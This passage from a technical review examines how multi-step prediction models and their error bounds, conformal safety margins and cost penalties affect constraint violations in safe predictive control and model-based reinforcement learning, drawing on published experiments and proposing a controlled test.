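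|ŷ(h)| ≤ 1 − τ(h) at every step h.

The true position is at most τ(h) from the predicted one, so it stays inside the corridor.

An invented example shows how much the method of obtaining τ matters. Suppose the one-step error is at most ε = 0.01 metres and one step of the model stretches distances by a factor of at most L = 1.1. The error recursion then bounds the error after 20 steps at 0.57 metres. Suppose the engineer also identifies a bound of 0.15 metres for 20-step predictions directly from data.

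| Source of the bound | Error bound at step 20 (m) | Permitted positions (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Chained one-step errors | 0.57 | ±0.43 |
| Identified directly | 0.15 | ±0.85 |

The direct bound roughly doubles the usable width. The chained bound exceeds one metre from step 26 onward, so the planner rejects every plan, even one that stays in the middle of the corridor.

Bounding the multi-step error directly gives a smaller bound than chaining one-step bounds only where chaining overstates the error. If unpredictable pushes move the real robot by up to a centimetre a step, and the real system amplifies the effect of each push by 10% a step, no predictor can bring the worst-case error after 20 steps below 0.57 metres.

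### Identifying a bound for each horizon

Terzi, Fagiano and colleagues (2018), in *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control*, identify a separate linear model and error bound for each horizon h:

1. Find the smallest λ for which some linear model predicts every recorded output h steps ahead to within λ plus the known limit on sensor noise.
2. Multiply λ by a factor α above 1, because new data may bring larger errors than the recordings.
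3. Keep every model that fits all the recordings within this enlarged limit.
4. For each of these models, find its largest disagreement with any other on the recorded inputs, add αλ, and enlarge the result by a second safety factor.
5. Use the model with the smallest bound.

The method assumes a stable linear system with one input and one output, bounded sensor noise and sufficiently varied data. It also assumes that both safety factors are large enough, which finite data cannot confirm because the estimate of λ approaches its true value from below. In a simulation with 500 samples and α = 1.2, the direct bounds were far smaller than the chained ones. The direct bounds also fell as the horizon grew, because the output then depended more on the planned inputs, which are known exactly, and less on noisy past readings.

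Terzi, Farina and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data* that the direct model's error bound is never larger than that of any one-step model chained h times. The chained model is also a linear h-step predictor, and the proof bounds the h-step error of both models in the same way. An engineer can therefore keep a chained model and bound its h-step error directly instead of chaining one-step bounds.

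The 2021 paper uses the direct bounds in a controller for a simulated system whose output must stay within ±10. An earlier controller by the same team, from *Learning-based predictive control for linear systems* (2018), had to tighten this limit to ±7.7 at every step. The new limits range from ±7.4 to ±9.3 and are wider than ±7.7 at nine of the ten steps. In exchange, the new controller carries out ten actions before it plans again, so it responds to new measurements once a second instead of ten times a second. This comparison covers the width of the limits, not the controllers' performance.

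### Why an acceptable plan can disappear

*State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control* (Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) shows that chained and direct predictions lead to the same plan when the linear model is known. The two differ once the engineer has to estimate the parameters. In a chained model, an uncertain coefficient enters the 20-step prediction as its twentieth power, and computing the exact range of outcomes is generally intractable. Engineers instead enclose the possible states in a simple shape and propagate it step by step, forming a "tube" that can be considerably wider than the exact range.

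In a direct model, the parameters enter the prediction linearly, so a short formula gives the safety margin. One part of the margin covers random disturbances, and the other grows with the uncertainty in the parameters and the size of the planned actions.

Direct models are harder to identify, however, because their extra parameters raise the estimation error, as in the fully observed systems that Somalwar and colleagues analysed. Successive 20-step stretches of a recording also overlap, so they share most of their disturbances. A valid confidence bound has to account for this correlation, which depends on the dynamics the engineer is trying to learn.

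A controller that replans should also be recursively feasible, meaning that if it has an acceptable plan now, it is guaranteed to have one at the next step. Tubes provide this property, given a suitable condition on the final state, because each section of a tube follows from the one before. Separate predictors may not, because they can give different bounds for the same moment. Suppose the 20-step predictor puts the corridor robot at 0.84 metres with an error of at most 0.15. The true position will be at most 0.99 metres, so the plan is acceptable. One step later, the 19-step predictor puts the robot at 0.86 metres at that same moment, with an error of at most 0.16. The new upper bound is 1.02 metres, so the controller rejects the plan even though the earlier bound had already proved it safe.

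One solution is to carry out actions in blocks, as Terzi and colleagues do. In *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability*, Steffen and Cannon (2026) replan at every step instead. When a new prediction fails the check, their algorithm substitutes the earlier one, which remains valid if the robot continues with the earlier plan. It can also shorten the horizon temporarily if the final condition fails. They prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too and the robot never violates its constraints.

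The proof covers nonlinear systems, but it requires a guaranteed error bound at every horizon and a safe region in which a known controller can keep the system. The only test used a known system with two state variables. Steffen and Cannon doubled the three-step and four-step error sets to provoke a conflict, and the algorithm resolved it with substitutions at the first two replanning steps. The test therefore provides little evidence about learned models. Köhler and colleagues also leave open whether the wider permitted region improves control once the controller includes such modifications.

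### Allowing a small probability of violation

No worst-case bound exists if disturbances have no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise. A chance constraint instead allows violations with a small probability. If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, a margin of 8.2 centimetres keeps the robot clear of one wall with 95% probability.

Balim, Carron and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control*, use multi-step predictors to propagate uncertainty for chance constraints in linear systems with noisy sensors. Engineers can rarely measure the disturbances in their recordings, so Teutsch and Leibold (2026), in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances*, estimate them from inputs and outputs and set margins that allow for errors in the estimate. They prove that their controller is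 recursively feasible and satisfies its chance constraints in operation if the dynamics are linear, the disturbances have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the system's parameters lie in a known range, and a single feedback rule stabilises every system in that range.

Chance constraints of this type limit the risk at each step, not over a whole run. If violations at different steps were independent, a 5% risk at each of 20 steps would give a 64% chance of at least one violation.

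### Margins from held-out errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from a model's measured errors and needs neither linear dynamics nor a known noise distribution. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it to steer a robot among pedestrians. They assumed known dynamics for the robot and predicted the pedestrians' positions with a recurrent network that fed its own predictions back in. The margins come from this procedure:

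1. Set aside K recorded trajectories that the model did not train on.
2. Predict each trajectory and record the error at every horizon.
3. For each horizon, sort the K errors and take the one with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure over T steps.
4. Accept only plans that keep at least this much extra distance from the predicted positions.

If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as those set aside, its error at a given step is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors. With K = 2,000, δ = 5% and T = 20, the margin is the 1,996th smallest error, and the new error exceeds it with a probability of at most 5/2,001, or about 0.25%. Adding this risk over the steps gives at most a 5% chance that the error exceeds the margin at any of the 20 steps. With fewer than 399 trajectories, the required rank is higher than K and the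 margin is infinite. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, the errors stayed within the margins at all 20 steps on 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), above the required 95%. Part of this excess probably comes from adding the risks of separate steps, since large errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together.

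Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, while the guarantee allows a 5% violation rate. This is encouraging but not a strict test of the theorem, because the team calculated the margins for 30 steps although each run had 60, used the smallest margin found for each horizon, and let the controller relax the tightened constraint when necessary.

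If the robot carries out a plan without feedback, safety depends on the margins at every horizon. When the controller instead observes the pedestrians again and replans before each action, the proof uses only the one-step margins. But it assumes that an acceptable plan exists at every step, which depends on the long-horizon margins too. At the intersection, no acceptable plan covered the whole run, so the car planned five seconds ahead.

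### What a better model buys

The 0.25% risk in the rank calculation does not depend on the model's accuracy. A more accurate model has smaller errors and therefore a smaller margin, but the probability of exceeding that margin stays near the level the engineer chose. If both bounds in the corridor example were conformal margins with the same permitted risk δ, the better model would give the robot twice the width, which it could use to pass an obstacle or take a shorter route.

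Replacing a loose worst-case bound with a 5% margin can increase violations, because the robot then uses space that the loose bound had kept empty. If the engineer instead improves the model and leaves the margin unchanged, the robot gains no room but should violate the constraint less often. Better predictions can also reduce violations in cases where wide margins had left no acceptable plan and forced the controller to relax its constraints.

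### When the margin stops being valid

A conformal margin is valid only if new trajectories resemble the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not change how pedestrians move. This assumption fails if someone jumps aside because the robot has come too close.

The assumption is harder to satisfy for a learned model of the robot itself, because the robot's actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose an engineer measures errors under a cautious policy that drives at half a metre per second, and gets a margin of 15 centimetres. The planner uses the room this leaves to drive twice as fast, the wheels begin to slip, and the errors reach 40 centimetres. Calibrating again under the new policy gives a wider margin, which changes the policy again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines repeated policy updates with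 an adversarially robust form of conformal prediction to address a related problem, in which the robot and its surroundings influence each other.

Searching over many plans can also invalidate the margin. A pedestrian's predicted position is the same for every candidate plan, so a valid margin around it protects all of them, but a dynamics model makes a separate prediction for each action sequence. If a planner compares 1,000 sequences and each has a 0.25% chance of exceeding the margin at a given step, two or three probably will, and the planner may select those. The calibration data should therefore come from plans that the planner has selected.

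Robust conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues suggest for such cases, gives a margin that is valid for all distributions within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The engineer has to know how large a change to allow for, and a larger allowance widens the margin. Adaptive conformal prediction instead widens the margin after large errors and narrows it after small ones. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such margins to build safety filters while the robot plans. An adaptive margin can follow gradual change, but it widens only after a large error, which is too late if that error causes a collision.

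Engineers can check any margin in operation by counting how often the real error exceeds it, and Terzi and colleagues recommend using this count to adjust their safety factors. Small risks take time to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of exceeding the margin is below 0.25% per step, engineers need about 1,200 independent steps in which the error never exceeds it. In practice they need more, because successive errors are correlated.

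## Do better long-horizon models violate fewer constraints?

No published experiment appears to test directly whether better long-horizon models violate fewer constraints. A direct test would train two copies of a dynamics model, one with a one-step loss and one with a multi-step loss, give both to the same safe planner, and count violations in the real environment. The available studies change several parts of the system at once, or measure reward but not cost. They do show that penalties and cost limits can greatly change the number of violations while the model's design and training loss stay the same.

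### From training loss to violation

A new training loss can reduce violations only through a chain of four effects:

1. The loss reduces the state error over the horizon that the planner uses.
2. The smaller state error makes the predicted cost more accurate.
3. The more accurate cost leads the planner or learning algorithm to a safer choice.
4. The safer choice leads to fewer violations in the real environment.

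Multi-step training may not reduce the state error, or may reduce it only at horizons that do not matter for safety. Somalwar and colleagues proved that one-step training gives more accurate rollouts when a stable linear system is fully observed and data are plentiful. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that a car has to look ahead only as far as the time it needs to stop. If the wheeled robot drives at one metre per second and can brake at two metres per second squared, it can stop within half a second, or 25 steps. When it replans at every step and only has to avoid a fixed zone, better predictions of step 100 may help it find a faster route but will not make it safer.

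Predicting the state more accurately may not make the predicted cost more accurate. The zone covers a small part of the room, so correcting a large error in the middle of the room can leave the predicted cost unchanged. If the agent has to learn the cost function, that function may be less accurate than the dynamics model. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost model for a simulated robot in a maze recognised 20–30% of the hazardous states after an initial phase of 30,000 steps, and needed about 500,000 training steps to perform well. Early in training, a planner using this cost model would have missed most of the hazards even with perfect dynamics.

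A cost model trained only on recorded states can also fail on predicted ones, as Talvitie found for rewards. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) reports that this problem noticeably hurt its planner, though less than compounding state error did. It addressed the problem by training the reward model on both recorded and predicted states.

A model that predicts cost accurately at every step can still lead to an unsafe choice if its rollouts are too short. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022) explain in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* that shorter rollouts limit compounding error but make the predicted total cost too low. Suppose the limit is a cost of 25 over a 1,000-step episode, and the robot incurs cost at a steady rate. An algorithm that compares the cost of a 100-step rollout directly with this limit will accept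 up to ten times the permitted rate. They correct for this with an adjustable parameter.

Finally, the algorithm may compensate for a poor model. Many safe learning methods penalize predicted cost and raise the penalty weight whenever the real cost exceeds the limit. With a less accurate model, the weight settles at a higher value and the policy becomes more cautious, so the real cost may still end up near the limit. The model's errors then reduce the reward instead of causing violations. A better model may let the policy use more of its permitted cost, just as a smaller calibrated margin lets a robot drive closer to an obstacle.

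### Why a lower error can carry the same risk

Suppose the robot's planner chooses a path that passes 0.20 metres from the forbidden zone in the model's rollout. The robot enters the zone if it ends up more than 0.20 metres closer than predicted. One model's errors are unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres. Another model's errors are biased, so the robot ends up on average 0.15 metres closer to the zone than predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres.

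The biased model has the lower root mean squared error, at √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.16 metres compared with 0.20. Yet the chance of entering the zone is 16% with both, because in each case the robot enters when the error is more than one standard deviation above its average. At other clearances, the two models differ widely:

| Predicted clearance | Chance of entering, unbiased model | Chance of entering, biased model |
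|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 31% | 84% |
| 0.20 m | 16% | 16% |
| 0.30 m | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The direction of the bias also matters. If the real robot ended up 0.15 metres further from the zone than predicted, the root mean squared error would still be 0.16 metres, but a robot following a path with a predicted clearance of 0.20 metres would almost never enter the zone. A squared-distance loss penalises bias towards the zone and away from it equally.

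These figures are for a single path chosen in advance. A planner that searches will find the paths that the model predicts to be better than they are. Suppose it evaluates 100 short cuts that all actually pass 0.10 metres inside the zone, and accepts any with a predicted clearance of at least 0.20 metres. Accepting one requires an error of at least 0.30 metres in the unsafe direction. The unbiased model makes an error that large on 6.7% of the paths. If the errors on different paths are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one short cut is accepted. With the biased model, the chance is 0.13% for each path and 13% for at least one of the 100.

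Two models can therefore be equally dangerous on a fixed path but differ greatly in how dangerous they are when a planner uses them to search for a path. The average error on recorded trajectories does not measure this difference or the direction of the errors near the zone.

### Grading the evidence

Studies bear on the question more or less directly, depending on what they change and what they measure. From the most direct to the least, a study may:

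1. change only the model's training loss and measure the real cost;
2. change the type or size of the model and measure the real cost;
3. change only the length of the rollouts and measure the real cost;
4. measure prediction error alone.

Most research on multi-step training measures prediction error and sometimes reward. Lutter and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step losses in the same planner, which is close to the most direct test, but they reported reward rather than constraint violations. In their study and in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, better predictions did not always bring higher rewards, so lower prediction error alone is weak evidence of safety.

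### Changing the training loss

The closest experiment that reports real cost changed a different part of the loss. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent latent world model on camera images. Its loss has separate terms for predicting the next latent state, reconstructing the image, and predicting the reward and the cost. When they removed the reconstruction term on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot drives to a series of goals, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall during training.

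Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that reconstructs images more precisely also predicts costs more accurately. The result is good evidence that the training loss can affect real violations. But the reconstruction term helps the model represent what is in the camera image, such as a nearby obstacle, and does not train it on its own rollouts. Giving more weight to unsafe examples in the cost term also seemed to reduce the real cost, probably because such examples are rare in the data. Both changes improve cost prediction, but neither tests whether reducing long-horizon errors also improves it.

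At least one recent safe method uses a multi-step loss. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduced SPOWL, whose loss adds up errors in the predicted latent state, reward, cost and future values over several steps. A factor λ^t can reduce the weight of later steps. SPOWL also trains a cautious policy. It executes a plan only if the predicted long-term reward of the plan's first action is at least as high as that of the policy's action, and its predicted long-term cost is no higher.

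Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their method also uses the cautious policy, the switching rule and a cost threshold that adapts during training, so the result does not isolate the effect of the multi-step loss. The switching rule relies on learned cost values for both actions, and it can select an unsafe plan if those values don't reflect a hazard.

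### Changing the model

Huang and colleagues varied the size of SafeDreamer's latent state on a task with more obstacles, and larger states reduced real cost more. A larger state can hold more information about the obstacles, so this result does not isolate the effect of long-horizon accuracy either. Their 45-step video predictions look plausible but do not measure how far predicted obstacles are from their true positions.

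Comparing whole algorithms gives larger differences that are harder to interpret. On five image-based tasks, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as an earlier method, LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost. Both used 15-step rollouts and a cost limit of 2 per episode. SafeDreamer has a newer world model, but it also learns its estimates of future reward and cost differently, so the comparison doesn't show that better predictions caused the reduction.

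In the most informative comparison, Huang and colleagues gave a planner the true simulator, so its rollouts contained no prediction error. The planner still struggled to keep the robot safe on a task with moving obstacles, so removing prediction error was not enough. It looked 15 steps ahead and had no critic, which is a network that estimates the cost or reward beyond the end of the rollout. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the short horizon and the missing cost critic. A smaller search may also have contributed, because the planner tried only 150 action sequences at a time, compared with 500 in SafeDreamer's own planner.

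Errors in a learned cost model can also make a planner too cautious. SafeDreamer's planner multiplies the average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode, which avoids the underestimate that Jayant and Bhatnagar describe. With a limit of 2 per 1,000 steps, the total predicted cost over 15 steps must stay below 0.03, so a single predicted step inside a hazard rules out a plan. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero on the image-based tasks, because small errors in the cost model could then lead the planner to reject every plan.

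### Changing the rollout length

Longer rollouts let an agent foresee more distant hazards, but they also give errors more time to compound. Thomas and colleagues tried rollouts of 5 and 10 steps in their algorithm, SMBPO, and found that 10 worked slightly better. They used 10 in all their experiments and did not report separate violation counts for the two lengths.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) varied the horizon more widely, testing 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Its safety critic estimates future risk, and a "shield" corrects actions that the critic rates as unsafe. The tests used flat and uneven simulated ground, with noisy actions and sudden pushes. The shield improved robustness at every horizon. A horizon of 25 gave the most consistent results, while 1 was too short under strong disturbances and 50 could make actions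 too cautious, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. These tests varied the critic's horizon, not the accuracy of a dynamics model's predictions.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a method for training robots that act on images and instructions, tested whether predicted future states improve its cost estimator. On one obstacle task, using only the current state and proposed actions gave the most stable estimates. Adding future predictions improved safety only marginally and made the results less stable. This suggests that some costs can be predicted without an explicit rollout, at least over a short sequence of actions.

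### The effect of penalties and cost limits

Much stronger evidence exists for the parts of an algorithm that respond to predicted cost. SMBPO treats an unsafe state as permanent and gives the agent a reward of −C at every step after reaching one. Thomas and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the best policy avoids unsafe states if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. H* is the longest possible delay between the moment a violation becomes unavoidable and the violation itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and 1.7 for a delay of 100.

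Their guarantee for a learned model requires that the model predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the planner plan for the worst state in the set. In practice, Thomas and colleagues averaged over several models instead, because planning for the worst seemed to make the agent too cautious. They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, hitting the ground with the head. Setting C = 0 gives an existing algorithm, MBPO, which uses the same type of model trained with the same one-step loss. MBPO learned about as quickly but had more violations. Raising C reduced violations further but made the reward grow more slowly.

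Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, based their penalty on the model's uncertainty. They prove that

real cost ≤ predicted cost + γβ/(1 − γ) × average one-step error,

where β is the scale of the possible future costs. The average covers the states in the model's own rollouts, so errors far from the recorded data count. But rollout training does not necessarily reduce this error. The bound compares the model with what the real system would do from the predicted state, while rollout training pulls the prediction back towards the recording.

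The bound is also very loose. For costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, β can be 100, so the bound multiplies the average error by 9,900. An average ‖P̂ − P‖₁ of 0.001 could add almost 10 to a total cost that cannot exceed 100. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the theoretical penalty with κ times an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Their method, CAP, raises κ after an episode whose real cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

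The experiments compared fixed values of κ with the adaptive version on two tasks, a half-cheetah with a speed limit and a racing car that was supposed to avoid skidding. The cost and return below are from the end of training, while the violations are the number of episodes over the limit during training.

| κ | Cheetah return | Cheetah cost (limit 152) | Violations in 100 episodes | Car return | Car cost (limit 0) | Violations in 200 episodes |
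|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

On the cheetah, the adaptive penalty cut the number of episodes with violations from 80 to fewer than 2 and reduced the return by 8%. The type of model and its training loss were the same in every row, although each agent collected its own data. If κ is allowed to adapt, a comparison of two training losses could easily miss a difference between the models, because κ would rise to offset the worse model.

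LAMBDA handles uncertainty by drawing five plausible sets of model parameters, predicting the future with each, and using the highest of the five predicted costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova et al., 2022) tests it on six image-based tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, with 15-step rollouts and a cost limit of 25. The final cost was below the limit on every task, ranging from 9.1 to 23.1, and the return averaged 10.1.

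As and colleagues then changed the algorithm while keeping the same type of world model. Averaging the five predictions instead of using the worst produced policies that were less safe and had lower returns. Removing the constraint left the return about the same on most tasks but made the policies unsafe. A planner without a critic did considerably worse than the learned policy with the same world model. The robot often could not see its goal, and the planner, which looked only a short way ahead, failed to find it.

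SafeDreamer's largest reductions in cost also came from adding a safety objective. It builds on DreamerV3, which has a similar world model but optimises only reward. On a car-racing task with a cost for skidding, DreamerV3 earned a return of 775 at a cost of 580, and SafeDreamer earned 763 at a cost of 0.04. On a harder racing task, the cost fell from 56 to 0.4, and the return fell from 32 to 25.

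In *SafeDojo*, removing the adaptive weight on cost raised the share of runs that completed the task to 68% but lowered the share that completed it safely to 46%. In work on diffusion planners, adding constraints to an already trained model had similarly large effects.

The model still matters because a penalty can work only if the model predicts some of the danger or is highly uncertain where its predictions fail. In the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, the spread between predictions was far too small, and a penalty based on such a spread may be too weak where the agent needs it.

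### Fewer violations through faster learning

Model-based methods often have fewer violations during training because they need fewer real steps. Jayant and Bhatnagar's method needed a third to a quarter as many steps as its model-free equivalent and had about 60% fewer violations in total. If both methods had violated constraints at the same rate per step, the shorter training alone would have cut the total by 67–75%, so the lower total is not evidence that the learned policy was safer per step.

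Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, report a similar pattern on simulated walking robots. Their method satisfied the constraints about as well as model-free methods did, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Needing fewer samples makes training safer on a physical robot, since every training step carries some risk. A multi-step loss could therefore make training safer by speeding up learning, even if it had no effect on the safety of the final policy.

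### A decisive experiment

An experiment that isolates the training loss should start with a fixed data set. If each agent collects its own data, a safer agent will see fewer hazards, and the models will soon differ for reasons unrelated to the loss. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Train identical networks on the same recordings with a one-step loss, a multi-step loss with the full gradient, and a multi-step loss with a stop-gradient. Repeat each with at least 20 random seeds.
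2. Give every model to the same planner, with a known cost function, a fixed horizon and a fixed number of candidate plans. Leave out uncertainty penalties and adaptive weights. Include the true simulator as a reference.
3. For each plan that the planner selects, record the state error, the error in clearance, the predicted cost and the real cost.
4. Repeat the test with several safety margins, and compare the violations of models that earn the same reward.
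5. Add the uncertainty penalty and the adaptive weight, first separately and then together, and finally let the agents collect their own data.

Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, with both fixed and moving hazards, would suit this test. Each task should have one version with the full state and one with the velocities hidden, because the theory for linear systems favours the one-step loss when the full state is available and the multi-step loss when velocities are hidden. Multi-step updates are slower, so the losses should be compared once with equal numbers of updates and once with equal computing time.

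The measurements in line 3 would show at which step the multi-step loss stops helping. If it reduced the state error but not the clearance error in the selected plans, the model would have improved mainly on predictions that don't affect clearance in those plans. If the clearance error fell but violations did not, the cause would more likely be the horizon, the search or the robot's own feedback.

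The test would need many more episodes than usual. Telling apart violation rates of 10% and 5% of episodes takes about 430 independent episodes for each training loss, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer used five training runs per task and ten evaluation episodes at a time. Episodes from the same trained model share its errors, so adding training runs is more useful than adding episodes per run.

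Researchers could test the later links with less effort, without training any dynamics models, by adding artificial errors to the true simulator's predictions. They could hold the root mean squared error fixed at each horizon and vary only the bias and its direction, then scale all the errors up and down. If violations barely changed when the errors halved, a better training loss would be unlikely to make that planner safer.
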